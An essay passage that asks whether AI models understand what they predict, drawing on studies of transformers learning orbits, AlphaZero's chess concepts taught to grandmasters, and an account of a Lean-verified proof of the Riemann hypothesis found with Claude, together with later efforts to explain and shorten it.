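A physicist can roughly answer the last question without a calculation. The Sun would pull twice as hard while the Earth moved no faster than before, so the Earth would fall inwards and its year would become shorter. A calculation confirms this and shows that the Earth would come as close as a third of its present distance from the Sun, with a year of about 141 days. A table of the Earth's past positions gives the length of the year but doesn't answer this question.

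A model could still pass by remembering a textbook's answer, so the questions have to be new. New questions can also be hard to mark. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a benchmark of 220 what-if questions for language models, 113 of them about science and technology. The questions have no single correct answer, so the benchmark scores both the chain of causes in a reply and the quality of its explanation. Tests with new questions are more reliable in mechanics and mathematics, because examiners can often work out the correct answer.

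### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had also gone from describing orbits to explaining them. The transformer was trained to predict orbits and predicted the planets' paths very accurately.

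Vafa and colleagues tested what the model had learned by giving it a small amount of data from a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examining how it extrapolated. A model that already represented orbits in terms of gravity should have needed only a few examples, because Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. They then described the model's predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and the resulting force law was nonsensical.

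The failure may say more about this model than about transformers in general. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which set out to explain it, found that small design choices determine what such a model learns. A transformer that could use a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit ellipses, while one that could use only the most recent positions came to represent forces. There is a simple reason why this might work. If x₁ and x₂ are a planet's last two positions, a short time Δt apart, and a is its acceleration, the next position is approximately

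x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ + a(Δt)².

A model limited to the last two positions has too few points to fit a curve, so to predict well it must in effect compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

Vafa and colleagues' model was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so its failure is weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026. The test would also be hard to repeat with those models, because Newton's laws appear many times in their training data.

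One could reply that accurate prediction is enough. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be next year doesn't need the model to represent force. A stronger reply is that understanding is just prediction over a wide enough range. If a model gave correct answers for comets, tides and a Sun with twice the mass, it would be hard to say what it still lacked.

The stronger version seems right to me about tests, but it does not answer the objection to the orbit model, which was accurate only on the kind of prediction it was trained to make.

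Vafa and colleagues also trained models further on new tasks that depended on the true laws, and found that models whose extrapolations fitted those laws better did better on the tasks. What a model has learned beyond its predictions can therefore affect how well it transfers to new tasks. CoEvo's slope estimate, which could not predict a new motion, had a similar weakness.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

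Because AlphaZero learned without human games, its weights may hold chess knowledge that people lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn some of it.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished positions in which AlphaZero followed a particular plan. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that were teachable and new. They checked whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and testing it on others. A concept counted as new if human games did not already contain it.

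Four top grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Teaching is good evidence of transferable knowledge because the learner has to manage without the teacher. A grandmaster who learns from AlphaZero and then finds the right move in an unfamiliar position can't be copying a stored answer, and has no access to AlphaZero's weights or search. What the grandmaster learned must therefore be general enough to apply to more than one position and simple enough for a person to use.

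But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage. A comparison group that studied ordinary grandmaster games between the two tests would help separate these effects. Better results on positions chosen to illustrate a concept don't show that the players would win more games. And because the players learned from examples, they may have picked up a good habit they can't explain, which falls short of an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

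Researchers could run the same kind of test on LLM-based search. They could give one group of people the ideas from a finished search on circle packing, and give a second group an equal number of ideas the model wrote before the search. Both groups would then try to improve packings of other shapes, and any difference between the groups would come from what the search added.

### A proof that computers checked first

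On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and had no written version for people to read.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three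 standard axioms.

These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why in a way that a person could follow. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them, with a readable proof about fluid flow first and the Riemann proof last.

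A text can also be readable and wrong. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simpler problem, looked for a similar situation in the Riemann hypothesis, and guided Claude to it. The argument derives from a method Stepanov had used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts a point several times, as a repeated root of an equation, and there is no obvious way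 to do this with whole numbers.

Claude supplied much of what followed. Alpöge and Claude were considering replacing the repeated counting with theta lifts, operations that carry one highly symmetric function to another. Claude suggested chaining about √X of these operations together for a sum over the primes up to X. For X = 1,000,000, the chain would have about 1,000 operations. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses.

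The timeline in this account is also relevant to accumulation, because one company's AI helped to develop an idea from another company's AI into a much larger result. It begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related determinant argument as part of a large release of AI-generated results, and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. But a person made the connection. Alpöge, who understood both problems, recognised OpenAI's argument as a form of Stepanov's method without the repeated counting.

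This fits Buzzard's remark in Fortune (2026) that understanding is fundamentally knowing what to ask. But it is only one case, reported by a participant, and nobody knows whether Claude would have made the connection if it had simply been given the October results and the Riemann hypothesis.

### What mathematicians could explain by December

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into an estimate about primes and two steps that derive the hypothesis from the estimate. Mathematicians could soon explain those two steps.

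1. Add up the primes and their powers up to x, with suitable weights, and subtract the total one would expect. The difference, apart from a constant, is a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. The wave from a zero with real part σ has a height proportional to x^σ.
2. If every zero lies on the critical line, where σ is one half, the waves together never exceed about 0.046√x. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like x^0.6. At x = 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants, that is 10⁶⁰ compared with 10⁵⁰ for √x.
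3. A wave rises as well as falls, so an upper bound is enough to rule it out. The proof combines several such differences in a way that prevents the wave from cancelling out. It shows that the combination stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2) with Y as large as one likes.
4. No zero can therefore lie to the right of the critical line. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so none can lie to the left either.

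The hard part is the upper bound in step 3, which requires the chains of theta lifts and much modern number theory. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems and dated 22 November, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses. The Lean code proves what is needed, but the guide proves none of the thirteen outright on paper. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved. By early December, mathematicians could explain why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but had not written a readable proof of the bound.

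An explanation written afterward may also not match the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not match the written proof. *The architecture of the announced proof* reduces this risk by linking each step to the relevant Lean code.

### What a shorter proof adds

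On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which is about 220 times shorter than the original. This version also passed Rubinstein's checks. At 500 lines a day, reading the original would take 93 years, and reading this version would take about five months.

A shorter proof is easier to study, but it doesn't necessarily explain more. If a proof establishes the same estimate separately for 100 cases, using 100 lines for each, replacing those 10,000 lines with a general argument of 200 shows readers that all the cases hold for the same reason. Replacing 500 explicit steps with one command that tells the computer to find them also shortens a proof, but the reader learns less. Sernau's group also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one, which suggests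 that the shortest version was not the easiest to follow.

Holtz lists Sernau's simplification among the works her derivation follows, so shortening has already helped people in one respect. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give more credit for digesting proofs, which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Ye (2026) did something like this in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, which proves the August result on the zeta zeros again from two older papers.

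Examiners could test how much each of the two editions explains by asking its readers what-if questions, such as which lemmas would fail for another family of functions, or whether the argument would still hold if the bound applied only on shorter ranges. Lean can check some of the answers, because one can change an assumption and see whether the code still compiles. If it doesn't, this proof needs the assumption, but another proof might not.

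### Using a theorem that nobody can explain

Some further discoveries need only that a theorem be true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results became theorems as soon as the proof was certified, even though nobody could explain the proof.

One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. Eric Bach later proved that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the test always gives the right answer for a number n after a short calculation with each whole number up to 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 calculations. People can use the test without knowing anything about theta lifts.

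Other discoveries would need the proof's methods. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians hope to apply the proof's ideas elsewhere, but that in late November it was too long and rough to tell whether they could. Later proofs can use a theorem in a Lean library straight away, whereas a method can help with a different theorem only if a person or system recognises where it applies.

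Whether this makes the proof incomplete depends on what one wants from mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede hold that people must be able to share a proof and gain insight from it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics for its reliability in support of science and civilisation, which a computer-checked proof provides. Both positions are compatible with the theorem being true.

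An experiment could measure how useful the methods are to an AI system. Alpöge expects the approach to extend to an even wider family of functions, covered by the extended Riemann hypothesis. Researchers could ask fresh copies of one model to attempt that extension, giving each copy either the statement of the November theorem, the 76,000 lines of Lean, or the best written explanation. If the copies with the Lean code made more progress than those with only the statement, the proof would contain methods that the model could reuse. If the copies with the written explanation made even more progress, human understanding of the proof would have helped the model too.
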